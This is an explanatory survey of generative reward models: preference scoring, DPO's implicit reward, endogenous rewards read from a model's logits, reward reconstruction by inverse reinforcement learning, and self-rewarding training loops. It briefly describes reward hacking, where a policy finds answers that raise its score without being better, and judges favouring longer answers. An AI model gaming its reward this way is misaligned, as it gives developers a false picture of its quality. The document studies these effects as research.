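# Generative reward models trained to imitate another model's rewards, or their own: methods and known limits

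## What a generative reward model is and what it can imitate

A generative reward model is a language model that judges other models' answers and gives its judgment as text: a score, a "Yes" or "No", or the letter of the better of two answers, often after some written reasoning. Developers use these models to rank answers, select training data, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and shifts towards those that score well. The judgments that a generative reward model learns from at first came from people, but now they often come from a stronger language model or from the model being trained. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the resulting rewards.

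### Why a policy needs a reward model

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, which differs from answering well. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes a large pretrained model that had to complete a sentence about the US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and a gambling law. To turn such a model into a useful assistant, the developer needs a signal of which answers are good. A program can often check a sum or a piece of code, but usually not advice, a summary or a short story. Human judgments are expensive. Lambert puts the cost of a single preference label at a dollar or more from a human and under a cent from a frontier model.

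Training also requires a large number of verdicts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models for up to 1,200 steps, sampling eight answers to each prompt, and a judge graded every answer. Hosting the reasoning judges took as many machines as training the models. The model that learns to give better answers is called the policy, and the model that scores its answers is called the reward model.

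The classical reward model learns from preference pairs. An annotator sees a prompt *x* and two answers, and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supposes that each answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the difference between two scores fixes how often a judge prefers one answer to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

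Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Developers build the reward model by adding a small layer to a language model, which turns the model's final internal state into a single score. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)), which pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's.

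The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the result, and a score of 3.2 means little by itself. The loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Z-Reward* for cases where annotators have already rated both answers on a fixed scale, because the model can keep widening a gap that should stay at, say, half a point. They train on the size of the gap instead.

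### Judgments as text

A generative judge keeps the language model's ordinary output. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) give the model a problem and a proposed solution, add the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and take the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. A token is the unit of text that a language model predicts, either a word or part of one. This is pointwise judging, in which the model scores each answer separately. The probability carries more information than the printed word because it distinguishes a "Yes" at 55% from a "Yes" at 99%.

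The judge can also write out a check of the solution first, and the reward is then the probability of "Yes" given that check. A single check can be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues sample 32 and average the probabilities. In one of their examples, a man saves 20% by bundling two streaming services that cost 10 dollars each, and the proposed solution does not account for the word "each". A conventional reward model that outputs a single number gave this wrong solution 0.999 out of 1, while the reasoning judge gave it 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues selected this example, but their overall results also favor the reasoning judge. When a trained reasoning judge chose among a model's candidate answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

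For tasks such as writing a poem, where answers aren't simply correct or incorrect, a pointwise judge gives a grade. In Liu and colleagues' work, the judge assigns an integer from 0 to 9, and the reward is the expected score, Σ x·p(x), which is the sum of each possible grade times the probability that the judge gives it. Suppose the judge has a 60% chance of giving one answer a 7 and a 40% chance of giving it an 8, while another answer has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely grade is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6. This difference matters a good deal in reinforcement learning, because common algorithms compare each answer with others sampled for the same prompt. If eight sampled answers all get a 7, comparing them gives no signal for training the policy.

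In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and gives a verdict, typically the letter A or B. *Reward Auditor* (2025) defines the reward as the log-probability of the verdict token. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a verdict relates to the classical score. If the judge prefers an answer to a fixed reference answer with probability *p*, then under Bradley-Terry the difference between their scores is log(p / (1 − p)), so a 90% preference is a lead of about 2.2. Pairwise judging does not require the Bradley-Terry assumption, and a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of single scores can represent. Pairwise judging also takes more compute in training, since eight answers need only eight grades when judged individually but form 28 pairs. The order of the two answers can sway the verdict, so a widely used prompt that Lambert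 reproduces tells the judge to ignore the order, as well as the length of the answers.

### No reward is stored inside the model

A language model's weights define a probability for each possible next token, given the text so far. The model doesn't also store a reward for each answer, so anyone who wants one must calculate it from those probabilities or train an extra layer to derive it from the model's internal states.

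"Internal reward" can refer to several calculations. One is the model's written verdict. Another is the implicit reward, the scaled log-ratio between a trained model's probability for an answer and a reference model's. A third, the endogenous reward, uses only one model's next-token scores, with no reference model or further training. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the endogenous reward. The paper describes a reward as already latent in any model trained to predict the next token, and treats the probability of "Yes" as a special case of its formula. Different rewards derived from the same scores can still disagree. For example, a model may give a popular misconception a high probability as an answer, but give "Yes" a low probability when asked whether that answer is correct.

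A model's written verdict can change depending on whether it reasons first. Mahan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with no training as a judge, on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs. It agreed with the recorded preference in 52.25% of cases, barely above chance, when it had to name the better answer immediately, and in 67.75% when it reasoned first. On a second test, the figures were 60.60% and 75.18%.

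Reasoning before scoring does not always help. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the mean of a judge's score distribution consistently beat its most likely score, and that leaving out the reasoning often improved the results, by as much as 6.5 percentage points in the example given. The paper's explanation is that a judge that reasons first puts nearly all its probability on one grade, so taking the mean adds little. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, likewise found that using the whole distribution usually beats taking the printed score, though the best range of scores varied with the judge and the dataset. A claim that a judge reproduces a model's "own" reward is therefore incomplete without the prompt and the method used to get a score from the judge's output.

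### How a judge learns to imitate

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies inputs and target texts, and training raises the probability of each target token. For a judge, the target may be "Yes", a grade, or a page of reasoning that ends in either. Zhang and colleagues point out that keeping every explanation with the right verdict lets in many poor ones, because a model guessing between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. They gave the model that wrote the explanations a correct solution for comparison, but left that solution out when they trained the judge.

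Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen text relative to that of the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen reference copy of the model. The texts are usually a policy's answers, but they can also be judgments, in which case reasoning that led to the right verdict is chosen over reasoning that led to the wrong one.

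In reinforcement learning the model writes its own text and receives a reward for it. Liu and colleagues used this to finish their reasoning judges. A judgment earned close to 1 if its grade was near the teacher's, less as the squared error grew, and −1 if the output was not a valid grade. The gain was mostly tidiness: malformed outputs fell from between 5 and 10% to under 1%. When the model in training is a policy, the usual objective is

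maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where *r* comes from the reward model, and β sets the price of drifting away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The penalty is there because a policy can find answers that raise its score without being any better, a failure known as reward hacking.

KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two are identical, and its value generally depends on which distribution comes first. If the reference gives two possible answers probabilities of 90% and 10% and the policy gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.51 from policy to reference and about 0.37 from reference to policy. When the policy comes first, the penalty is largest where the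 policy often writes things that the reference would hardly ever write. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their default set-up after seeing no benefit from it.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher, and when both are judges the student learns to reproduce the teacher's verdicts. The student learns more from the teacher's probabilities than from its final choice, since "7 at 60%, 8 at 40%" contains more information than "7". In the older, offline form, the teacher writes the text and the student learns to match it. Lambert explains that a student trained this way must continue its own text once in use, so an early mistake leads to passages unlike anything it saw in training, and further mistakes follow. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on it. This often requires both models to divide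 text into the same tokens.

A student model can learn to imitate a teacher's grades without copying its reasoning. In *Z-Reward*, which grades generated images from 1 to 5, a 27-billion-parameter teacher reasons before assigning a probability to each grade, and a 9-billion-parameter student learns to predict those probabilities directly. On the developers' own test set, the teacher matched human preferences in 89.6% of cases and the student in 88.6%. The student takes far less compute to run, which matters a lot when every training step needs thousands of grades.

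### The design choices

The methods in use combine answers to five questions, and most combinations are possible.

| Choice | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | The model itself; an earlier version of it; a stronger model; several specialists | Liu, Yu and colleagues: one stronger model, gpt-oss-120b |
| Signal the student copies | Label or grade; score distribution; written reasoning; token probabilities | Jin and colleagues: score distribution |
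| Form of the student | Single-number output; immediate verdict; reasoning, then verdict; a hybrid | Zhang and colleagues: "Yes" or "No", with and without reasoning |
| Training method | Supervised fine-tuning; DPO; reinforcement learning; distillation on the teacher's or the student's text | Mahan and colleagues: fine-tuning and DPO |
| Use | Ranking answers; filtering data; reinforcement learning | Zhang and colleagues: ranking |

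In self-rewarding, a model judges its own answers and learns from the resulting preferences. Learning from several specialists is so far better documented for policies than for judges. Lambert describes final models that learn from separate teachers for mathematics and code, with each teacher weighted according to the prompt.

Some designs don't fit into a single row. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), the model writes criteria, an evaluation and a grade for each answer, and a second model then computes the actual reward from its internal state just before the written grade. In *RM-Distiller* (2026), the teacher improves an answer, then scores the improved version given the rejected answer's score as an anchor, which yields steadier score gaps for the student to learn.

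How good the copy must be depends on its intended use. Ranking needs only the right order among a handful of answers. Filtering data by a cut-off needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which Bradley-Terry scores are not guaranteed to be. Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use, because the policy changes in response to the judge and keeps producing kinds of answers that are new to it. Even so, the reward may carry very little information. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) derives it from a judge's scores for the tokens "Yes" and "No", and when the answer is a Python program, the judge reads the code but nobody runs it.

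### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, shows the judge a prompt with a better and a worse answer and measures how often it favours the better one. Its four subsets are chat, hard chat, reasoning and safety. RM-Bench also tests judges on pairs, but the worse answer differs from the better one by a subtle error, and the style of both varies, so a judge that favours long or heavily formatted answers loses points. According to Lambert, generative judges have tended to score lower than conventional reward models on such tests.

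AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard evaluate policies using a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares the policy's answers to a fixed set of instructions with a baseline model's answers, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins. Because judges tend to favour longer answers, the length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Arena-Hard works the same way on harder prompts. Its second version includes a creative writing subset and uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the default judge, so a high score there means that another language model preferred the policy's answers.

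## The view that a reward can be read from a model's own probabilities

The simplest proposal is to take a judge's reward from the language model's own probabilities. On this view, a model that has learned to continue text by capable people has also learned which continuations they favour, and a formula can turn its probabilities into a score. Nobody has to collect preference labels, write a judging prompt or train a second model. Li and colleagues make the most ambitious version of the claim, suggesting that the separate reward-modelling stage may become obsolete. They also object to prompted judges on principle. Such judges are cheap and often work, but they rely on the unverified assumption that a strong model's verdict is a good proxy for human values, whereas a reward derived from the model's training objective would have a proof behind it.

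### The reward implied by preference training

The implicit reward comes from the usual reinforcement learning objective, with its KL penalty weighted by β. For a prompt *x*, the policy π* that maximizes this objective has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

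r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is impossible to compute in practice because it sums over every text the model could write. But it has the same value for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two of them. The remaining term, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. DPO substitutes it for *r* in the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy until the implicit rewards fit the recorded preferences. One network then serves as both policy and reward model, which explains the subtitle of the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, "Your language model is secretly a reward model".

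The implicit reward measures how much preference training changed an answer's probability. If training doubled the probability, the implicit reward at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. An answer whose probability did not change gets zero, even if it is a likely answer.

The algebra holds for any two models, even without DPO training, because there is always some reward for which one model is the optimum relative to the other. That reward may still work poorly on new answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) argues that implicit rewards often generalize worse than rewards from a separate scoring layer because they rely more on superficial token-level cues.

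### The reward implied by next-token scores

The endogenous reward needs no reference model. It is derived from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) had already shown that one such method, inverse soft Q-learning, amounts to ordinary next-token training with an extra regularizing term, and they used this connection to fine-tune models. Li and colleagues apply the same connection to trained models to extract a reward without changing any weights.

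They treat writing as a series of decisions. The state s_h is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a_h is the next token. At each state the model computes a raw score f(s, a), called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(f(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(f(s, a′)/α)

The sum runs over all tokens a′, and α is a temperature, usually 1. In reinforcement learning, the soft Q-function Q(s, a) is the reward for choosing *a* in state *s*, plus the highest total of later rewards and entropy bonuses that a policy can expect. The entropy bonus, weighted by α, rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. The best policy for this total chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), which is the formula above with Q in place of f.

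A shared form alone would prove little. The stronger point is that the two training objectives coincide. Inverse soft Q-learning looks for the Q that maximizes, over all tokens in the demonstration text, the sum of

Q(s, a) − α · log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α)

and this expression is α times the log-probability of the token. A language model that maximizes the probability of its training text has therefore also solved the inverse reinforcement learning problem, with its logits as the Q-function.

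Q mixes the reward for the current token with everything expected later, so the last step is to take the later part away. Write V(s) for α · log Σ exp(f(s, a′)/α), the soft value of a state. The inverse soft Bellman operator subtracts the value of the next state:

r(s_h, a_h) = f(s_h, a_h) − V(s_{h+1}) = α · log π(a_h|s_h) + V(s_h) − V(s_{h+1})

Suppose a model with α = 1 can begin its answer with "Paris" (logit 2) or "Lyon" (logit 0). The value of this state is log(e² + e⁰), or about 2.13. After "Paris", the model can end with a full stop or an exclamation mark, each with logit 1, so the value of that state is about 1.69. The reward for "Paris" is then 2 − 1.69 = 0.31. The reward for the full stop is its logit, 1, because nothing follows it. The total reward for the answer is 1.31.

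There is a shorter way to the same number. Over a complete answer, each V(s_{h+1}) cancels against the V of the following step, and only the value of the prompt is left:

r(x, y) = α · log π(y|x) + V(x)

The endogenous reward of a complete answer is its log-probability plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the example, the log-probability is −0.82 and the prompt term is 2.13, so the reward is 1.31. Since all answers to the same prompt share the prompt term, the answers the model is more likely to write get higher rewards.

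### What the theorems guarantee

Both of Li and colleagues' theorems assume that the training text came from an expert whose writing is optimal for the true reward plus the entropy bonus. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the assumption as requiring near-optimal expert demonstrations. Let επ be the largest gap between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token in any state, and let H be the answer's length in tokens.

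By Theorem 1, the probability of preferring one answer to another under the endogenous reward differs from the true probability by at most α · H · επ / 2. If the model imitates the expert perfectly, its reward reproduces the expert's preferences perfectly. But the guarantee weakens quickly. For a 500-token answer and α = 1, the bound reaches 1, where it rules nothing out, once επ reaches 0.004, an error of 0.4% in one token's probability. This error is the worst case over all states, including those that never occur in the training text.

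Theorem 2 concerns a new policy trained by reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. The upper limit on how far this policy can fall short of the expert grows with H · επ, while the limit for the original model grows with H² · επ. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors, the weakness that Lambert describes in students trained only on a teacher's text. A smaller upper limit doesn't prove that the new policy does better in a given case. The theorem also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum. Since the reward is the log-probability plus a constant, that optimum is a policy that always writes the single most probable answer.

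This view depends heavily on its assumption about the expert, but pretraining text comes from millions of people with different aims, many of them mistaken. If nine in ten writers who answer a question repeat the same error and the rest answer correctly, a model that imitates them well gives the error a reward about 2.2 higher than the correct answer (log 9, at α = 1). The model also assigns probability to each wording separately, although an answer's quality depends mostly on its meaning. A correct answer with ten equally common phrasings has its probability split ten ways, so a less common mistake with only one phrasing can get a higher reward than any of them.

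Defenders can reply that the prompt determines which expert the model imitates. Li and colleagues tested this with a dataset of preferences from four fields, using a system prompt for each field. With the academic prompt, the endogenous reward was higher for the recorded choice in 76.9% of academic pairs and 52.6% of entertainment pairs. With the entertainment prompt, the figures were 30.4% for academic pairs and 72.1% for entertainment pairs. Each prompt worked best on its own field, so an instruction changes the reward a good deal, though it can only draw on distinctions that the model already makes.

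### How the endogenous reward performed

Li and colleagues computed the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They compared this reward on RM-Bench with three prompted judges built on the same model and four reward models trained by other developers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the better answer. In the hard pairs, the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

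| Method | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork 8B, trained | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron 340B, trained | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Prompted, "Yes" or "No" | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Prompted, pairwise | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
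| Prompted, grade from 1 to 10 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 15.5 | 75.5 | 57.7 | 44.2 |

This is a respectable result for a method that requires no training. However, the lead of 0.1 over the best trained model means little, because the endogenous reward averages about 71.5 across the four subjects but 70.2 across the three levels of difficulty, a larger difference than the lead. For the trained models, the two averages are the same. The endogenous reward's advantage comes from chat. In mathematics and code it scores below both trained models in the table, and on the hard pairs it performs at chance level, below all three prompted judges. One would expect a measure of how typical an answer sounds to struggle on the hard pairs, because style favours the wrong answer there.

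The prompted judges were also weak baselines, because they were instructed to give only a word or a number, without the written reasoning that had raised Mahan and colleagues' results so much. On a second benchmark, with thousands of different user preferences, the endogenous reward averaged 59.3% and the pairwise judge 56.9%. All these scores came from an instruction-tuned model, so the test can't isolate what pretraining alone contributes.

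The score Li and colleagues tested also differs from the one in the theorems. They gave later tokens less weight, arguing that early tokens influence everything after them. On RM-Bench, each token counted 7% less than the one before, down to a floor of 3% after about 50 tokens. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel. Next-token training doesn't determine these terms, because adding the same constant to every logit in a state shifts V but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Such shifts can change which answer wins under the weighted sum, whereas in the unweighted sum they cancel except at the prompt.

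In their reinforcement learning test, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using a frozen copy of the same model to compute the reward. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, to 10.7 points on Minerva (from 12.1 to 22.8). The reward counted each token 5% less than the previous one, with no minimum weight, so the first 60 tokens carried about 95% of the weight in solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. The reward therefore depended very little on whether a long solution ended in the right answer.

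The sample solutions suggest that training may instead have made the model's answers tidier. Before training, the model answered an algebra problem by writing a Python program, making up the program's output and then expressing doubt about it. After training, it gave a short, direct solution. Such changes can raise a benchmark score considerably without improving the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues described their results as initial and promised more in future versions, but the paper's submission history lists only the version of 29 June 2025.

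The paper describes two limits of its method. Repeating the method brings no further improvement, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward that produced it, and a reward extracted from the new policy would lead back to the same policy. The method may also reinforce the model's biases, since a model can earn a high reward for output that fits its learned patterns but is false or harmful. The paper suggests adding occasional corrections from people or from rules.

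Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, build on the endogenous reward but object that it measures statistical likelihood, not whether a deduction is sound. Their method samples several solutions to each problem, keeps those that pass a final check, and combines them into a consensus. Each step then gets an additional reward if it brings the model closer to that consensus. They report gains of 8.5 to 14.2% in reasoning accuracy over standard endogenous rewards. If later steps count in full, the additional rewards cancel over a complete solution just as the V terms do, so they change the credit for each step but not the ranking of whole solutions. New information about correctness has to come from the final check.

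### When two readings of one model disagree

The implicit and endogenous rewards can give opposite rankings for the same model. Suppose a DPO-trained model gives answer 1 a log-probability of −40 and answer 2 a log-probability of −38, and the reference model gives them −45 and −38. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are

- answer 1: 0.1 × (−40 + 45) = 0.5
- answer 2: 0.1 × (−38 + 38) = 0

and answer 1 comes out ahead. By log-probability answer 2 is ahead, because the model is about 7.4 times as likely to write it. Under Bradley-Terry, the implicit reward gives answer 1 a 62% chance of being preferred, while the endogenous reward, with α = 1, gives it 12%.

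Both calculations are correct. Preference training made answer 1 about 150 times more likely, but its probability started so low that answer 2 is still more common. The implicit reward measures what training changed, while the endogenous reward reflects what the model now tends to write. The implicit reward is better for recovering the preferences used in training because it factors out how likely the reference model already was to write each answer. However, it requires access to the reference model, which developers don't always release.

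The implicit and endogenous rewards differ in their choice of baseline. If the reference model gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability, the implicit reward would equal β times the log-probability plus a term that depends on length, and the two rewards would rank answers of equal length identically. The trained model's weights don't determine which baseline is right. How often the two rewards disagree in practice matters most when a model trains on its own judgments.

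### A teacher's probabilities as a student's reward

One model can score answers that another model wrote. Li and colleagues propose using a large teacher's endogenous reward to train a smaller student by reinforcement learning. They argue that this would teach the student more deeply than copying the teacher's output, because the student would optimize for the principles behind the teacher's judgment.

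The algebra supports a more modest description. Let T be the teacher and S the student, and let the student earn log T(y|x) for each answer it writes, along with an entropy bonus of equal weight. The prompt term V(x) drops out because the student can't affect it. Writing H(S) for the student's entropy, the objective is

E[log T(y|x)] + H(S) = E[log T(y|x) − log S(y|x)] = −KL(S ‖ T)

where the averages run over answers that the student writes. Maximizing the left side is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from student to teacher. This is called the reverse KL because the student comes first, whereas ordinary training on a teacher's text minimizes the divergence with the teacher first. On-policy distillation commonly uses the reverse form, so reinforcement learning on a teacher's log-probabilities with a full entropy bonus is imitation of the teacher. At the optimum the student writes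 each answer exactly as often as the teacher does.

Without the bonus, a student that always writes the teacher's more likely answer gets a higher reward than one that copies the teacher's proportions. If the teacher gives one answer 70% and another 30%, the copying student gets an average log-probability of −0.61, while the other student gets −0.36. With the bonus, the copying student's total rises to 0 and the other's stays at −0.36.

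This also explains how a model can seem to improve by training on its own endogenous reward. When the teacher is a frozen copy of the student, a full entropy bonus leaves nothing to learn, because the student already matches its teacher. Any change comes from weakening the bonus, which shifts probability toward answers the model already found likely. Li and colleagues' mathematics experiment used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. If the reference is the original model and all tokens count equally, the best policy under that penalty raises each answer's probability to the 101st power and rescales. If two answers start at 55% and 45%, the first becomes nearly certain. That helps when the most likely answer is correct, but otherwise makes the model more likely to repeat its error.

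### Rebuilding a reward from behaviour

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, a problem called non-identifiability that is as old as inverse reinforcement learning. Some differences between these rewards are harmless. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the best policy, nor does doubling both the reward and β. Shifts in credit between neighbouring tokens cancel over the answer, which Li and colleagues use to prove their second theorem. But the choice of reference model changes the ranking of answers, as in the two-answer example. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for every answer perfectly explains any model's behaviour if the model is its own reference.

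Several researchers accept that trained models carry information about a reward but fit a separate network to recover it. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also treats pretraining as imitation but argues for explicit reward models, partly because they can filter out poor answers when a model is in use. *IR³* (2026) objects that DPO's implicit reward is too closely tied to the policy's log-probabilities for an auditor to decompose and repair.

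The basic experiment is to train a model on a known reward, hide the reward, and try to reconstruct it from the model's outputs. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used a toxicity classifier as the known reward and two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The reconstruction is a single layer on top of a frozen model, trained to score the detoxified model's text higher than the original model's. The loss gives double weight to toxic text that is scored too high.

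The reconstructed rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% and 88.52% accuracy. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the training pool was 1,500 sentences from a toxicity dataset, half of them toxic, used as if they were perfect demonstrations. The larger model's reconstruction classified slightly better than the classifier it was meant to recover, which is useful for filtering toxic text but means the reconstruction was not an exact copy. In a simpler trial with single adjectives, the reconstruction identified 90% of the non-toxic cases, but the rank correlation between its scores and the true ones was only 0.40, so a reward can categorize cases correctly and still order them wrongly within each category.

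Joselowitz and colleagues then used the reconstructed rewards to train models afresh. The 70-million-parameter model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.7% after training on the true reward and to 6.2% after training on the reconstruction. The difference between those two results was within the variation between runs. The larger model's probability fell only slightly, from 23.7% to 22.2% with the true reward and 22.3% with the reconstruction. When the original training had gone badly, training on the reward reconstructed from it raised the smaller model's probability to 16.5%.

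The same experiment shows the ambiguity. It produced 60 reward models, one from each round of fitting. Among eight that classified about equally well, some gave large penalties to toxic text while others gave large rewards to harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a practitioner can pick the version that suits the task. But it is a weakness for anyone who wants to know what the model was trained to do, because the practitioner, rather than the model, determines which version is chosen.

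The same group at Imperial College London later tried to narrow the range. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to pairs that the reconstruction got wrong or scored almost equally. Training on their reward reduced toxic output to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the true reward. They also measured how far each reconstruction was from the true reward after removing differences of scale and offset. The version with the best classification results was farther from the true reward (0.82) than its standard counterpart (0.71), although the paper's text says it had the smallest distance. Only the versions with access to true toxicity labels came closer to the true reward than the standard methods did.

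In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) represented the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. They divided the pairs of outputs into five batches and updated the distribution after each. A policy trained on the reward from the first batch learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off mid-sentence. Training on rewards from later batches lowered toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, and it did not produce these failures. The estimated uncertainty also rose steeply for text unlike the training data, which gives an auditor some warning of where the reconstructed reward is unreliable.

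However, a narrow distribution shows agreement only among the rewards considered, and Bou and colleagues considered only weighted sums of fixed text features. This simple form suits toxicity. On a helpfulness dataset, the reconstructed reward picked the preferred answer in 72.5% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 72.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. In all three studies, the researchers had chosen the hidden reward themselves and could compare outputs from before and after training. An outsider examining a commercial model would usually lack both advantages.

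## The view that a model can improve by judging its own answers

A reward computed from a model's log-probabilities favours whatever that model already tends to write. Self-rewarding instead uses the model's written judgments of its own answers, and the updated model becomes the judge after each round of training. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed this loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* to avoid two problems with ordinary preference training. Human labels may limit a model to what people can recognize as good, and a frozen reward model can't improve as the policy does.

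A model can't add information to itself by training on its own output, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it may hold knowledge that it can't easily use while writing. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A model can quickly compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no efficient method is known. Training can store the results of such a search in the weights, which Huang and colleagues call sharpening. When they sampled 50 answers and kept the most probable one, the result was often better than choosing the most likely token at every step. Their simplest training method works only if good answers are already probable enough to appear among the samples.

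### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started with Meta's pretrained Llama 2 70B and a small amount of human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people ranked the answers. They used 3,200 examples to teach the model to follow instructions and 1,630 to teach it to judge. The collection lacked the written justifications needed for the judging examples, so a model trained on the first set wrote them, and the researchers kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. The model's training therefore relied on some human judgment from the start.

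The judging prompt tells the model to award up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. With this prompt, and before any training as a judge, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. It agreed on only 26.6% with a prompt that described the five grades as a multiple-choice list.

Each round then has five steps:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
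2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer three times, and the average is the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model takes over both jobs.

The model trained on the human data, M1, produced 3,964 pairs for training M2, which produced 6,942 pairs for M3. The rejected answers seem essential. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on 11,254 answers with a perfect score, it did no better than the baseline.

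The loop also relied on two other models, despite its name. One wrote the prompts, and the other, Anthropic's Claude 2, compared successive versions during training to help decide when to stop. Neither model supplied any preference pairs, but Claude 2 influenced which version went on to the next round.

### The original results

The table shows how the model changed from round to round. The baseline learned only from the instruction examples, and M1 also learned from the judging examples. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10.

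| Measure | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | not given | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench, all questions | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, maths, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Agreement with human rankings, by pair | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Rank correlation with human rankings | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |

GPT-4 judged that the answers improved in both self-rewarding rounds. It preferred M3's answer to M2's on 47.7% of prompts and M2's on 12.5%, with the rest tied. But the average answer more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, and these win rates aren't corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same trend. This is some reassurance, but the sample was small and the judges had invented the method.

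Training on human-ranked judging examples raised the model's agreement with human rankings by 13.6 points, before it had trained on any of its own verdicts. The two self-rewarding rounds added 3.0 more, for a total of 16.6. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following the instruction to judge. When they left out the judging examples, the model's scores clustered at 4, and so many answers tied that each round produced at most about 500 pairs. The policy still improved, but far less than it did with the judging examples.

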